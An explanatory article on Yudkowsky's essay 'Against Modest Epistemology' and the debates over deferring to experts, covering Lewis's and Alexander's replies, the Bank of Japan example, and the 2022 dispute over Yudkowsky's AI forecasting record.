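# Yudkowsky's "Against Modest Epistemology" and the Disputes over Deferring to Him on AI Risk

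## What Yudkowsky argued in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He has warned for more than two decades that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. He has no university degree and built much of his following through essays on how to reason, many of them for LessWrong, the web forum he founded.

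Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when an outsider can expect to know better than expert institutions. One chapter, "Against Modest Epistemology", also appeared online as an essay. Modest epistemology is his name for the view that people should be very hesitant to trust their own reasoning when others disagree, which he thinks is mistaken. Gregory Lewis wrote a long defence of modesty, and the blogger Scott Alexander raised objections to the book. By 2022, readers were arguing over how far to defer to Yudkowsky's own forecasts of AI catastrophe.

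In this debate, a person defers when they let someone else's judgement settle or shift what they believe or do without having checked the reasons behind it. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and gives 80% credence to a fracture, then learns that a colleague gives it 30%. If the colleague is equally well informed and equally good at reading X-rays, philosophers call the two epistemic peers. The radiologist's own impression is still 80%, but her all-things-considered belief, which allows for what others think, might be nearer 55%. The dispute is about whose opinions should move her, and how far.

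Yudkowsky also uses a distinction from research on planning. People who take the inside view judge a case by its details, while those who take the outside view judge it by how similar cases, or people in a similar position, have usually turned out. He cites students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with past assignments. He accepts the outside view for cases like theirs, where it would have given a more accurate estimate, but objects when people extend it to the question of whether they can think straight at all.

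The most respectable argument for modesty starts from a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two ideal reasoners begin with the same prior probabilities and then receive different private evidence. If their credences in some claim A become common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, then the credences must be equal. To prove this, let C be everything the two commonly know. C splits exactly into sets of situations that the first reasoner cannot tell apart, and that reasoner's credence in A is the same number, q₁, in every set. P(A | C) is an average of these credences, so it is also q₁. The same steps for the second reasoner show that P(A | C) is q₂. Since the two share a prior, P(A | C) is the same for both, so q₁ = q₂.

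The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions, concluding that if two people with the same priors keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't mean people become more rational by giving way. Aumann's reasoners never give way, he argues, but agree because each follows the evidence, including evidence about the other. By analogy, he points out, an all-knowing being would have credences close to 0 or 1, but nobody becomes more knowledgeable by pushing their credences to the extremes.

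### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky opens the book with an example that he calls cherry-picked. In an earlier paper he had remarked that Japan's monetary policy was deranged because the central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this. Macroeconomic data are thin, forecasts are poor, and Yudkowsky is not an economist, while the Bank of Japan employs many. He had got his opinion from economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner. He had seen some of them make correct predictions, and their logic seemed sound to him as far as he could follow it.

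His defence rests on incentives. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make a lot of money by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price, so an amateur who thinks they have found one should doubt their own judgement before they doubt the market's price. But nobody outside the Bank of Japan can correct its policy, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, so a visible error can last for years. On this account, how much people should doubt themselves when they disagree with an institution depends on how well people are rewarded for finding and fixing its mistakes.

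In April 2013, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank changed course and began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that inflation-adjusted GDP, which had been trending downward, immediately grew by 2.3%, and he estimates that trillions of dollars were at stake.

Official data contradict that account of the outcome. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in trend after Kuroda arrived. Himino (2025), a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, likewise describes output in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* as growing steadily since 2004 except during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

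The case for the policy is stronger than the evidence Yudkowsky gave for it. Hausman and Wieland (2014), in *Abenomics*, estimated that the government's whole economic programme added 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013, with monetary policy accounting for up to one point. Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Overcoming the Lost Decades?*, were less positive. They called the real effects modest, with growth of 0.9% a year and output below what forecasters had expected before the programme began. But growth per working-age person was 2.4%, ahead of the United States and Germany, and they still thought the monetary expansion had probably been worth its costs.

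Leika Kihara of Reuters (2024) reported that the Bank's own review found the stimulus had raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, and inflation by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Japan's economy was then worth roughly five trillion dollars a year, so the gain was roughly 65 to 90 billion dollars a year and would take at least eleven years to total a trillion. The Bank was evaluating its own policy, however. Its governor, Ueda (2024), in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, judged the overall effect positive so far but its size uncertain, and acknowledged that side effects might still grow. Hiroshi Yoshikawa, an economist whom Kihara quoted, thought the theory behind the stimulus was fundamentally wrong.

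A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that Kuroda never went far enough, since inflation stayed below the 2% target for years. The Bank of Japan had meant to reach that target in about two years, but it took until October 2026, nearly 14 years after adopting it, to announce that underlying inflation had "generally" reached it. Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026) attributes the recent inflation largely to external causes such as energy prices, so the announcement doesn't show that the bloggers were right either.

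So the bloggers were probably right about the direction, but the trillions are doubtful and the falling trend was an error. Barnett, who has no strong disagreement with Sumner's general view of monetary policy, thinks the error undermines a significant part of the book's thesis, and his objection has some merit. Yudkowsky chose this case to illustrate how an amateur can tell which expert is right and be confident of it. He may well have picked the right expert, but he then misread the result.

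A reader raised a separate difficulty with the example in the comments under the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. Yudkowsky was trusting economists with good track records over a committee with poor incentives, and a modest reasoner could have done the same without understanding the economics. Distinguishing the two views would require a case in which Yudkowsky backed his own analysis against every plausible authority and was right.

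His other main anecdote concerns his wife's severe winter depression, which commercial lightboxes did not relieve. He hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600, though he had found no published study of the idea, and reports that her symptoms mostly went away. This is one patient with no control, but it illustrates a part of his position that has little to do with confidence. He thinks that when a test is cheap and failure would do little harm, it is better to run the test than to agonise over whether one is entitled to the idea.

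### Learning whom to trust

Yudkowsky begins the essay by asking how he would have a brain spend its time if he were building it from scratch and knew its reasoning would have flaws. He answers that it should spend most of its time on the question in front of it, such as Japan's interest rates, rather than on its own competence to discuss them. It should spend less than half its time considering how reliable it and various authorities are, judging its own failings by the standard it applies to everyone else's. It should record how often other people turn out to be right and revise its estimates of them. If it gets strong, specific evidence that someone else is better at judging who is right, it should hesitate to trust its own verdict over theirs.

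Yudkowsky had met such a person in Anna Salamon, a colleague who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality. They disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort already spent on a failing plan. Yudkowsky wanted a carefully written script that local discussion groups could follow. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained his reasons, and she understood them but still disagreed. He went ahead with the script, which took a couple of months and was, by his own standards, a miserable failure.

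Yudkowsky had also judged that he was the one to trust in a dispute of this kind, and he was wrong about that too. From this second error, rather than from a count of whose first guesses were better, he drew a narrower conclusion than that Salamon is often right. He decided that he was no better than she was at telling which of two people is thinking more clearly, and so that something like the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's theorem really held between them. After that he avoided disagreeing with her once she had heard him out. He extends a similar courtesy to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who saw the importance of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) three years before he did. Yudkowsky had also been confident that Bostrom was wasting his time in academia, until Bostrom founded a research institute there. He remains sceptical of Bostrom's interest in "oracle"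 AI, which only answers questions, but he re-examines the idea from time to time because Bostrom still takes it seriously.

Yudkowsky also uses the Salamon episode against modesty. An outsider comparing reputations at the time would have sided with him, since he had the more impressive record as a teacher of rationality, and there was no majority or academic mainstream to consult. This is an argument against deferring to visible status, but a much weaker one against giving an epistemic peer's opinion equal weight, which would have moved him about halfway towards Salamon before he wrote the script.

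Some people think everyone should treat everyone else in this way. They argue that not everybody can be better than average at judging whose reasoning is sound, and that people who wrongly think they are have arguments for it too. When Yudkowsky pressed one of them for a formal version, that person described each brain as a black box receiver whose output signal is opinions. On this account, everyone got their box at random, so nobody may start out assuming that theirs is more accurate than average. Yudkowsky says he didn't start out assuming this. He learned rules of good inference, such as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities on evidence, watched other people break them, and practised not breaking them himself. He expects some advantage over people who have made no such effort, and regards this as a finding about the world.

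### The crackpot objection

The usual reply is that any crackpot could say the same. Someone once asked Yudkowsky, "But then what do you say to the Republican?", meaning that if he may overrule the experts whenever they seem to him to be failing, his political opponents may too.

Yudkowsky answers with Flon's Law, a programmers' saying that there will never be a language in which it is the least bit difficult to write bad code. He argues that verbal rules likewise can't force people to reason well, and that rules designed mainly to stop crackpots will be bad for everybody else, while the crackpots ignore them. That seems right about determined crackpots. But programming languages do differ in how many bugs an ordinary careless programmer produces, and the same may be true of rules for reasoning. A modest reasoner can grant that no rule will stop the fanatic and still ask which rules lead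 the average well-meaning person into fewer errors. The essay contains no evidence on that question.

His more technical complaint is that modest people throw information away. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a good reasoner conditions on everything known, including facts with unwelcome implications. Someone who knows Bayes's rule and wants to estimate their own accuracy should therefore estimate P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule), not P(accurate) for people in general. By Yudkowsky's account, a modest reasoner reduces "I have studied the research on bias and practised correcting for it" to "I use methods that I think are good", and then asks how accurate people who think that tend to be. That group includes creationists, so the resulting estimate is low.

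This is correct as a point about probability, but it leaves the value of P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule) unknown, and in practice everything depends on that value. Yudkowsky says his experience suggests the training helped him, but he offers no measurement.

Yudkowsky's "true rejection" of modesty, meaning his real reason for rejecting it, is that he has seen neither a sensible formal theory behind it nor modest people outperforming him and others through their modesty. He says he would start taking modesty very seriously if he saw both.

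### Rule M

Yudkowsky also tries to show that modesty leads to absurdity. He asked the man who had made the black-box argument why he did not believe in God, since most people on Earth do. "No," the man replied. "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he could not then say "just no" to an interpretation of quantum mechanics that many physicists accept. Someone who consistently averaged everyone's signals would have to put the probability of God's existence at 80%, or whatever the worldwide average is. One can avoid this by counting only the opinions of, say, members of the National Academy of Sciences, who mostly do not believe. But a believer can as easily count only priests, and choosing whom to count requires using one's own judgement.

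In his other example, a superintelligent AI system reflects that the many earlier agents who believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were all psychiatric patients, and all wrong. It remembers engineers building it, but the patients also tell vivid and unusual stories about their pasts. If it may consider only what it shares with them, it must conclude that it is a patient.

Yudkowsky thinks one principle produces both results, and he calls it Rule M, for modesty. In slightly condensed form:

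- Let X be a very general description that covers many specific beliefs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. X might be "my way of forming beliefs is better than average", X₁ "I trust the Bible" and X₃ "I use Bayes's rule".
- Suppose that the people who hold some belief in X have an average rate of error F, and that most of them think their own version is the exception.
- Then anyone who holds X₃ should take their own expected rate of error to be P(error | X) = F. They may not use P(error | X₃), or even ask what it is.

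He tests the rule on dreams. Let Y be the state of not thinking that one is dreaming. Y₁ is the part of Y in which a person is in fact asleep, and Y₂ the part in which the person is awake. Dreamers usually take themselves to be in Y₂, so under Rule M nobody may appeal to being in Y₂, however different waking life feels from the inside. All that remains is the share of each within Y. If people spend eight hours in twenty-four asleep, anyone reading this sentence should give a probability of about 33% to being asleep now. (The figure is generous, since a person in dreamless sleep has no opinion on the matter. With two hours of dreaming against sixteen of waking it would be 11%, which is hardly less absurd.)

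Rule M goes wrong because waking people have evidence that dreamers lack or cannot use. Yudkowsky says that a person can work out that they are not a rock, even though a rock cannot work out that it is one. In his example, the odds of being awake start at 2 to 1. If the steady, detailed experience of an ordinary morning is a thousand times more likely when awake than when dreaming, the odds rise to 2,000 to 1.

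The same arithmetic shows where the analogy with dreaming fails. If one in ten people who confidently reject expert opinion were right, the odds that a given dissenter is right would start at 1 to 9. If having studied cognitive bias were twice as common among those who are right as among those who are wrong, a dissenter who had studied it would have odds of 2 to 9, or about an 18% chance of being right. This person would have ignored no evidence and broken Rule M exactly as Yudkowsky recommends, but should still expect to be wrong. The dreaming case is easy because the evidence that separates waking from dreaming is overwhelming. The evidence that separates a sound dissenter from a deluded one is usually much weaker, and when it doesn't separate them at all, Rule M gives the right answer.

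Rule M is also Yudkowsky's own reconstruction. He says that modest people had not formalised their view, and that it took him some years to write down what he thought was at its heart. The people he cites in *Inadequate Equilibria* fit the rule only loosely. John told him that he rejects this kind of argument. An effective altruist in Oxford, whom Yudkowsky quotes, later said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood. The software developer Hal Finney did propose "abandoning personal judgment on most matters in favor of the majority view", but even he allowed departures from it for good and convincing reasons.

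The argument does establish that no one can defer on everything. A person has to choose which majority or which experts to follow and when to say "just no", and in making those choices they take their own reasoning at face value. Finney could accept this without much discomfort. The argument does not settle how much discretion a person should take, or on which occasions. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the incentives of the institution in question and whatever a person has learned about particular people, but he gives no way to quantify either.

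### Status and fear of failure

Yudkowsky argues that modesty is wrong before asking, in the next chapter, why people find it attractive, because he thinks it is bad form to explain a belief psychologically before refuting it. His diagnosis has two parts. The first is anxious underconfidence, a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. He recalls someone who liked physics but was training to be a nurse, because nursing was sure to work out. He estimates that about 90% of the advice he gives in person is to aim higher and 10% is a warning against overconfidence.

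Status regulation is the urge to slap down anyone who claims a higher status than they currently have. Yudkowsky says that he doesn't feel this emotion and was slow to notice it in others. On his account, people with little status offend others by setting out to do something important, and much talk of reference classes and the outside view is a polite way of asking "Who are you to act like some kind of big shot?" He observes that people heatedly accuse those with ambitious plans of overconfidence but almost never accuse those with timid plans of underconfidence, although both mistakes are equally bad for accuracy.

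These are one man's impressions of the people he talks to, many of whom came to him for advice, and modesty could be correct even if they are accurate. Yudkowsky himself is uneasy about them. When he wonders whether John sided with the Bank of Japan because of its rank, he says that writing the paragraph left a bad taste in his mouth, and that people willing to bet on their beliefs should simply be winning hundreds of dollars from him. John later did, by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

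## The case for deferring, and Scott Alexander's review

Yudkowsky complained that modest people had never formalised their view. Gregory Lewis had independently partly formalised it in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, published in October 2017, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's book. Lewis wrote for rationalists, as readers of LessWrong often call themselves, and for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He thought both groups were far too sure of themselves. He argued that on almost any question, the opinions of a person's epistemic peers and superiors should dominate that person's credence, and their own conviction should count no more than one peer's.

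Lewis begins with a mother who plans to get rich by betting that Google's share price will fall. Her family could point out that hedge funds are on the other side of the trade, that day traders rarely make money, or that everyone else at home thinks it's a bad idea. These points should stop her, even though none of them is about whether Google is overpriced. Yudkowsky would agree, since he thinks amateurs should not try to outguess share prices. Lewis wants people to reason this way about nearly everything.

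### Adam and Beatrice

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers who disagree about a tree. They have shared every consideration they can think of, but Adam still gives 0.8 credence to the tree being an oak, while Beatrice gives 0.4. Oliver has no opinion about the tree, but he knows both credences and knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they have the same information and the right credence can't depend on which of their two brains one happens to have.

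Suppose we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. If it is an oak, Adam's 0.8 scores 0.04 and Beatrice's 0.4 scores 0.36, an average of 0.20, while a credence of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while 0.6 scores 0.36. Either way, 0.6 does better by 0.04 on average than picking one of their credences at random. But it never does better than whichever of them was closer, so Adam should keep his own credence if he has good reason to think he is the better judge of trees.

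Lewis argues that moving to 0.6 doesn't require Adam to ignore what he knows about leaves, because his 0.8 already summarizes everything he has noticed. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then goes halfway back because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he ends at 0.7, having counted the leaves twice and given his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's charge that modest people throw information away, provided Adam used everything he knew about himself and Beatrice when he decided they were peers.

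Groups can double count too. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 and reports that as her opinion. Charlie, whose own impression is 0.4, then averages all three opinions and gets 0.60. The average of the three original impressions is 0.53, so Adam has had too much influence. Lewis therefore advises people to tell others their own impression and usually to keep their all-things-considered belief for private use. He thinks they should keep arguing for an unpopular theory, because nobody would discover anything if everyone merely deferred, while expecting that they are probably wrong.

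His case gets stronger as the number of judges grows. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than almost any single guess. If the guesses are independent and scatter around the true number with standard deviation σ, the average of n guesses has a standard error of σ/√n. Averaging ten guesses therefore cuts the standard error to about a third of that of a single guess, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

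The formula depends heavily on people's errors being independent. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because they read the same newspapers, averaging even a million guesses only halves the error. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Lewis relies on this point himself when he discounts popular belief in God.

### "How are you better?"

On most subjects, some people know far more than the rest of us, and Lewis recommends deferring to them rather than meeting in the middle. Someone with a sundial gains nothing by averaging its reading with that of an atomic clock. His rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer where they disagree. For example, an introductory economics course may seem to prove that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, but a poll of 38 American economists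 found them fairly evenly divided. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know of other considerations that bear on the question.

People who reject expert opinion usually have a theory about what is wrong with the experts. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If economists forecast badly, an amateur with no better record has only matched them at forecasting, and the economists still know more economics. If ideology distorts their judgement, it may distort the amateur's too. Drug companies have bad incentives, but they find it easier to produce favourable evidence for a drug that works. And someone who shows that philosophers are hopeless on consciousness still has to answer the clever people outside philosophy who have thought about it and disagree.

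The Bank of Japan story doesn't fully answer this question, because the governors' incentives explain why they might persist in a mistake but not why Yudkowsky would be right. He relied on bloggers such as Scott Sumner for that, and Sumner is himself rather modest. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that economists like him should look for the truth without regard to the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy if made dictator. When he looks at himself from far enough away, he sees "no objective reason to favor my view over Krugman's".

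Lewis suggests that anyone who thinks they have evidence the experts lack should show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds. He credits Pablo Stafforini with a version that works as a bet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion shifts substantially, and the contrarian pays it otherwise.

But it is often unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have dismissed the idea of a bomb vastly more powerful than any in use, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have accepted it. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God. Lewis admits that choosing between such groups begins to look like the inside view, though he thinks it can still take less work than mastering the physics.

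When the researcher Carl Shulman pressed him for numbers on some hard cases, Lewis put the probability that God exists at about 10%, that Jesus rose from the dead at 0.5%, and that anyone has ever achieved cold fusion at one in 100,000. With the first figure he answers Yudkowsky's challenge to the man with the black boxes, since it is neither the worldwide average nor "just no". Lewis discounts most believers because they did not reach their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because the field attracts believers. He goes no lower than 10% because some religious people reason extremely well. These adjustments are sensible, but each depends on his own judgement, and he concedes that they give him room to arrive at the answer he already wanted.

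Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis acknowledges that very few people accept a view as strong as his, and that most epistemologists lean towards standing firm when they disagree with a peer. A modest person should apparently defer to that majority and stop being modest.

Lewis would have people be modest about everything except modesty itself, and he offers what he calls incomplete defences of this exception. The epistemologists may only mean that a person is entitled to stand firm, and could still think that person would be more accurate by deferring. Many respectable theories, including Bayesian accounts of belief, also run into trouble when applied to themselves. Milder forms of modesty have the same problem. Ignoring disagreement altogether avoids it most easily, but that view is absurd. A man who thinks the bins go out on Thursday should surely reconsider when he sees all his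 neighbours' bins out on Tuesday.

That exemption weakens his argument but doesn't defeat it. He has looked at a question on which most specialists disagree with him, found their reasons unconvincing and kept his own opinion, which is what Yudkowsky wants to be allowed to do about quantum mechanics.

### Time-shares and three Christs

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (30 November 2017) defends modesty mainly as a protection against one's own mistakes. Alexander's father used to get talked into attending time-share presentations, and he came out of every one convinced that he had to buy. When the family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, he would reply that the salespeople had explained why their time-share had no hidden problems. Eventually he accepted that he was probably typical of the people impressed by these presentations, and he turned the offer down without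 having to find the flaw in the pitch, which he still found persuasive.

Alexander's other main example is *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, an account of three psychiatric patients on one ward who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none concluded that he was deluded too. Alexander imagines one citing the voice of the archangel Gabriel and another citing a vision of a dove, each dismissing the other's experience as a common symptom. These patients would be following Yudkowsky's advice to consider the specific evidence that sets them apart.

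Alexander grants that the outside view can also go badly wrong. About half of Americans believe in creation, so a person who gave both sides equal weight would have to give evolution a 50% probability. He wanted the book to explain how to tell this case from the three Christs, but found only vague tips. He calls this part of the book "basically a hit job on Outside Viewing".

Alexander particularly objects to Yudkowsky's demand to see modest people accomplishing great deeds. He writes that the point of modesty is that "it lets you avoid shooting yourself in the foot". He compares the demand to arguing that everyone should buy shares because Warren Buffett got rich that way and nobody became a billionaire by not buying them.

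The test could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people back their own theory against the experts, and 50 of them gain $10,000 each while 950 lose $1,000 each. All the impressive successes come from people who trusted their own theory, but as a group they lose $450,000. Yudkowsky could reply that missing an opportunity is also a mistake, and that the result changes when failure costs little, as with the $600 he spent on light bulbs. That is true, but it supports taking cheap gambles, which a modest person can do while expecting to lose.

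Yudkowsky says he expects his readers to reason better than the average person, and jokes that he will withdraw the claim if more than 30% of humanity reads the book. Alexander thinks he is probably right about them, but compares the book to one that tells everyone to buy lots of shares and comes in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. The advice may be good for Buffett, but anyone else who opens the package will think it is for them.

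Alexander is also unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's theory that modesty expresses anxiety about status. Suppose John has never taken a mathematics class and announces a proof that P = NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. People will say that he is almost certainly wrong, and they will be right, whatever they feel about his status. If the theory applies only when the doubters are mistaken, Alexander thinks it simpler to say that those doubters have misapplied a rule that usually works. Both explanations could be true, even of the same person. Resentment might explain why people get angry with John, but it isn't needed to explain why they doubt him.

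Still, Alexander calls *Inadequate Equilibria* a great book and urges people to read it. He praises its account of how institutions go wrong even when many people can see the problem. Sometimes the people in charge have nothing to gain from fixing it, or can't tell which of many complaints to believe. Sometimes the system is broken in several places, so no one person can repair it. He also repeats Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan story, including the instant recovery, which the official data contradict.

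### Other reviewers

Robin Hanson, whose work with Cowen on disagreement Yudkowsky cites, thought the book was really two books with little to connect them. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, he recommends the larger one, about broken institutions, and agrees that individuals can often beat official advice when they act for themselves. A driver with a satnav can ignore road signs that send traffic the long way round to please local residents, and an investor can buy an index fund when advisers recommend something more active. But two reasonable people could accept this and never disagree, so it doesn't show that disagreement is reasonable.

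The smaller book is about picking the right side when experts disagree, which Yudkowsky thinks his readers can often do. Hanson accepts that some people are better at judging whose reasoning is sound, and that they may have real signs of this ability, such as knowing Bayes's rule. But he objects that Yudkowsky gives no evidence that these signs work in practice, or that they make enough difference to justify the disagreements he defends. Readers would also need to judge better than the experts in the dispute, not just better than the general public.

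In an accompanying essay, Yudkowsky notes that about 10% of undergraduates don't show whichever bias a laboratory experiment tests for, and he thinks that with practice he could match them on overconfidence. Perhaps he could, but the students who avoid one bias aren't necessarily the ones who avoid another, and the experts in a dispute may include many people like them.

Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky really believes that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. People on many sides of many disputes believe this about themselves, and most of them must be wrong. Hanson accepts one good reason for immodesty. Someone trying to make a big advance is more likely to succeed if they actually have unusually good judgment, so they may as well assume they do while they work on it. He would prefer that they limit the assumption to that subject, if they can.

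The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was warmer. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he calls the book a little gem but thinks it attributes too much to incentives. In his own struggles with bureaucracy, about two-thirds of the time he traced the problem to a single person who could have solved it without losing anything and chose not to. He also found the last third of the book weaker, because Yudkowsky describes giving people advice but leaves out the details readers need to judge it.

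Peter McCluskey's *Book review* criticizes Yudkowsky's view of forecasting, comparing it with that of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well year after year. Yudkowsky says the outside view fails in novel situations because there may be no similar cases to look at. Tetlock found that superforecasters search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and he advises balancing the inside and outside views. McCluskey sides with Tetlock, partly because Tetlock knows more about the subject, which is itself an argument from modesty. The book did not convince McCluskey that modesty is generally harmful, though he thought it helped identify areas where it is.

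One LessWrong reader doubted that any general refutation of modesty could work, because sensible people don't hold it as a general principle. They think that certain people should distrust their own judgment on certain kinds of question, such as monetary policy, and these may not include the existence of God. The man who told Yudkowsky "just no" was therefore being consistent. If asked how they can be so sure which questions call for distrust, they can reply that this isn't one of them. On this view, the chapters about central banking and medicine address what people do believe, since they argue that particular questions don't call for such distrust, while "Against Modest Epistemology" refutes a position that hardly anyone holds.

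### A challenge to enter a tournament

A reader who had recently interviewed Tetlock commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, suggesting that Yudkowsky demonstrate his approach by entering a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, was funding one that was recruiting participants. The reader wrote that in Tetlock's research, carefully combined forecasts beat almost every individual, and that most of the people who did better were lucky and could not do it again. Yudkowsky did not reply in the thread.

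One reader thought superforecasters fit Yudkowsky's view, since they are better than others and can know that they are. Another answered that modesty has never required treating everyone as a peer. Tetlock had told him that ordinary forecasters' predictions were 10 to 30 times less useful than superforecasters', so he thought superforecasters should mostly ignore ordinary forecasters but still listen to one another.

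A commenter called Halffull then brought up "extremising", which means moving a combined forecast further from 50%, say from 70% to 80%. This makes the combined forecasts of ordinary people more accurate but those of superforecasters less accurate. The first reader took this as evidence that superforecasters are modest, reasoning that they have already learned from one another and adjusted their forecasts, so a second adjustment goes too far. Halffull thought they might instead be ignoring everybody else, which also fits the result.

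Under ordinary probability, listening to a peer can make someone more extreme. Suppose two people want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. Both start from a Beta(10,10) prior, which amounts to having already seen 10 heads and 10 tails. Each then watches 20 flips and sees 18 heads.

- Each person's estimate is (10 + 18) / (20 + 20) = 28/40, or 0.70.
- If they watched the same 20 flips, neither has anything to teach the other, and the estimate stays at 0.70.
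- If they watched separate flips, together they have seen 36 heads in 40, and the estimate becomes (10 + 36) / (20 + 40) = 46/60, or about 0.77.

In the last case, averaging their two answers would give 0.70 and waste half the evidence. Each should give the other's flips the same weight as their own, which moves both answers further from 0.50 than either was at the start.

This shows that Lewis goes too far when he says that Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they can't compare notes. Suppose they started at even odds and examined different, independent evidence, Adam the leaves and Beatrice the bark. His 0.8 means that the leaves favour an oak by 4 to 1, and her 0.4 means that the bark counts against an oak by 3 to 2. Combining the two gives odds of 8 to 3 for an oak, or a credence of about 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.6. Lewis concedes in a footnote that straight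 averaging isn't quite the right rule, but expects a better one to give much the same answers. That holds when people have the same evidence and differ only through mistakes. When they have different evidence, they need to know what the other person saw, and they often can't work that out from a credence alone.

Neither calculation shows whether Yudkowsky is anybody's peer. To judge that, Lewis also wanted a track record. In the comments under his essay, he wrote that immodesty rests on the claims that experts often fail badly enough for an amateur to beat them and that the amateur can reliably tell when they do. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Lewis was unimpressed by the examples in the book, since the argument about Japan came from a recognised authority and the light bulbs had helped one patient. He credited the rationalists with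 one big success, on AI, and little else.

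## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Jeffrey Ladish summarised the essay in a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). According to his summary, Yudkowsky claims that humanity is very likely doomed, because AI alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, but that people should still do whatever most increases the log odds of survival, in a frame of mind he calls dying with dignity.

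The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds. Yudkowsky was therefore not telling people to give up. When an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death without a fight, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" Some readers took the whole essay for a joke because of its date. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes.

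### What counts as a track record

Seven weeks later, a forecaster who writes as Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Yudkowsky had been mocking the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. When its users moved their predicted date for an early form of human-level AI several years earlier, he wrote of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had jumped ahead of six years before.

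Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says trouble is brewing, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that anyone who wants credit as a forecaster must register their forecasts in advance and make them clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened. They must also attach numbers and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

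Yudkowsky's taunt contains the sound idea that a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Someone who fully expects to raise a probability from 30% to 50% next month should raise it now. But Yudkowsky had published no distribution of his own for comparison. He had written that naming particular years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and that his stated probabilities might be stupider than his intuitions, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as Tetlock found.

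Yudkowsky answered in the comments. On 18 April, after Metaculus had moved its date by about five years, he had asked what it would be forecasting in three years. He took his question to imply that the date would move again, and within a month it had moved about as far again. He claimed a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". One reader objected that most Metaculus users would also have expected another five-year shift within the next three years. Another pointed out that if the date had not moved, everyone would have forgotten the question. Both were right, since Yudkowsky had given no probability and no outcome would have counted against him.

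Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought this standard was too narrow. Hardly anyone in the field meets it or tries to. Under Jotto999's definition, he wrote, the chemist Linus Pauling's track record would include neither his discoveries nor his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks should make up 1% to 10% of the evidence on how well someone reasons about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

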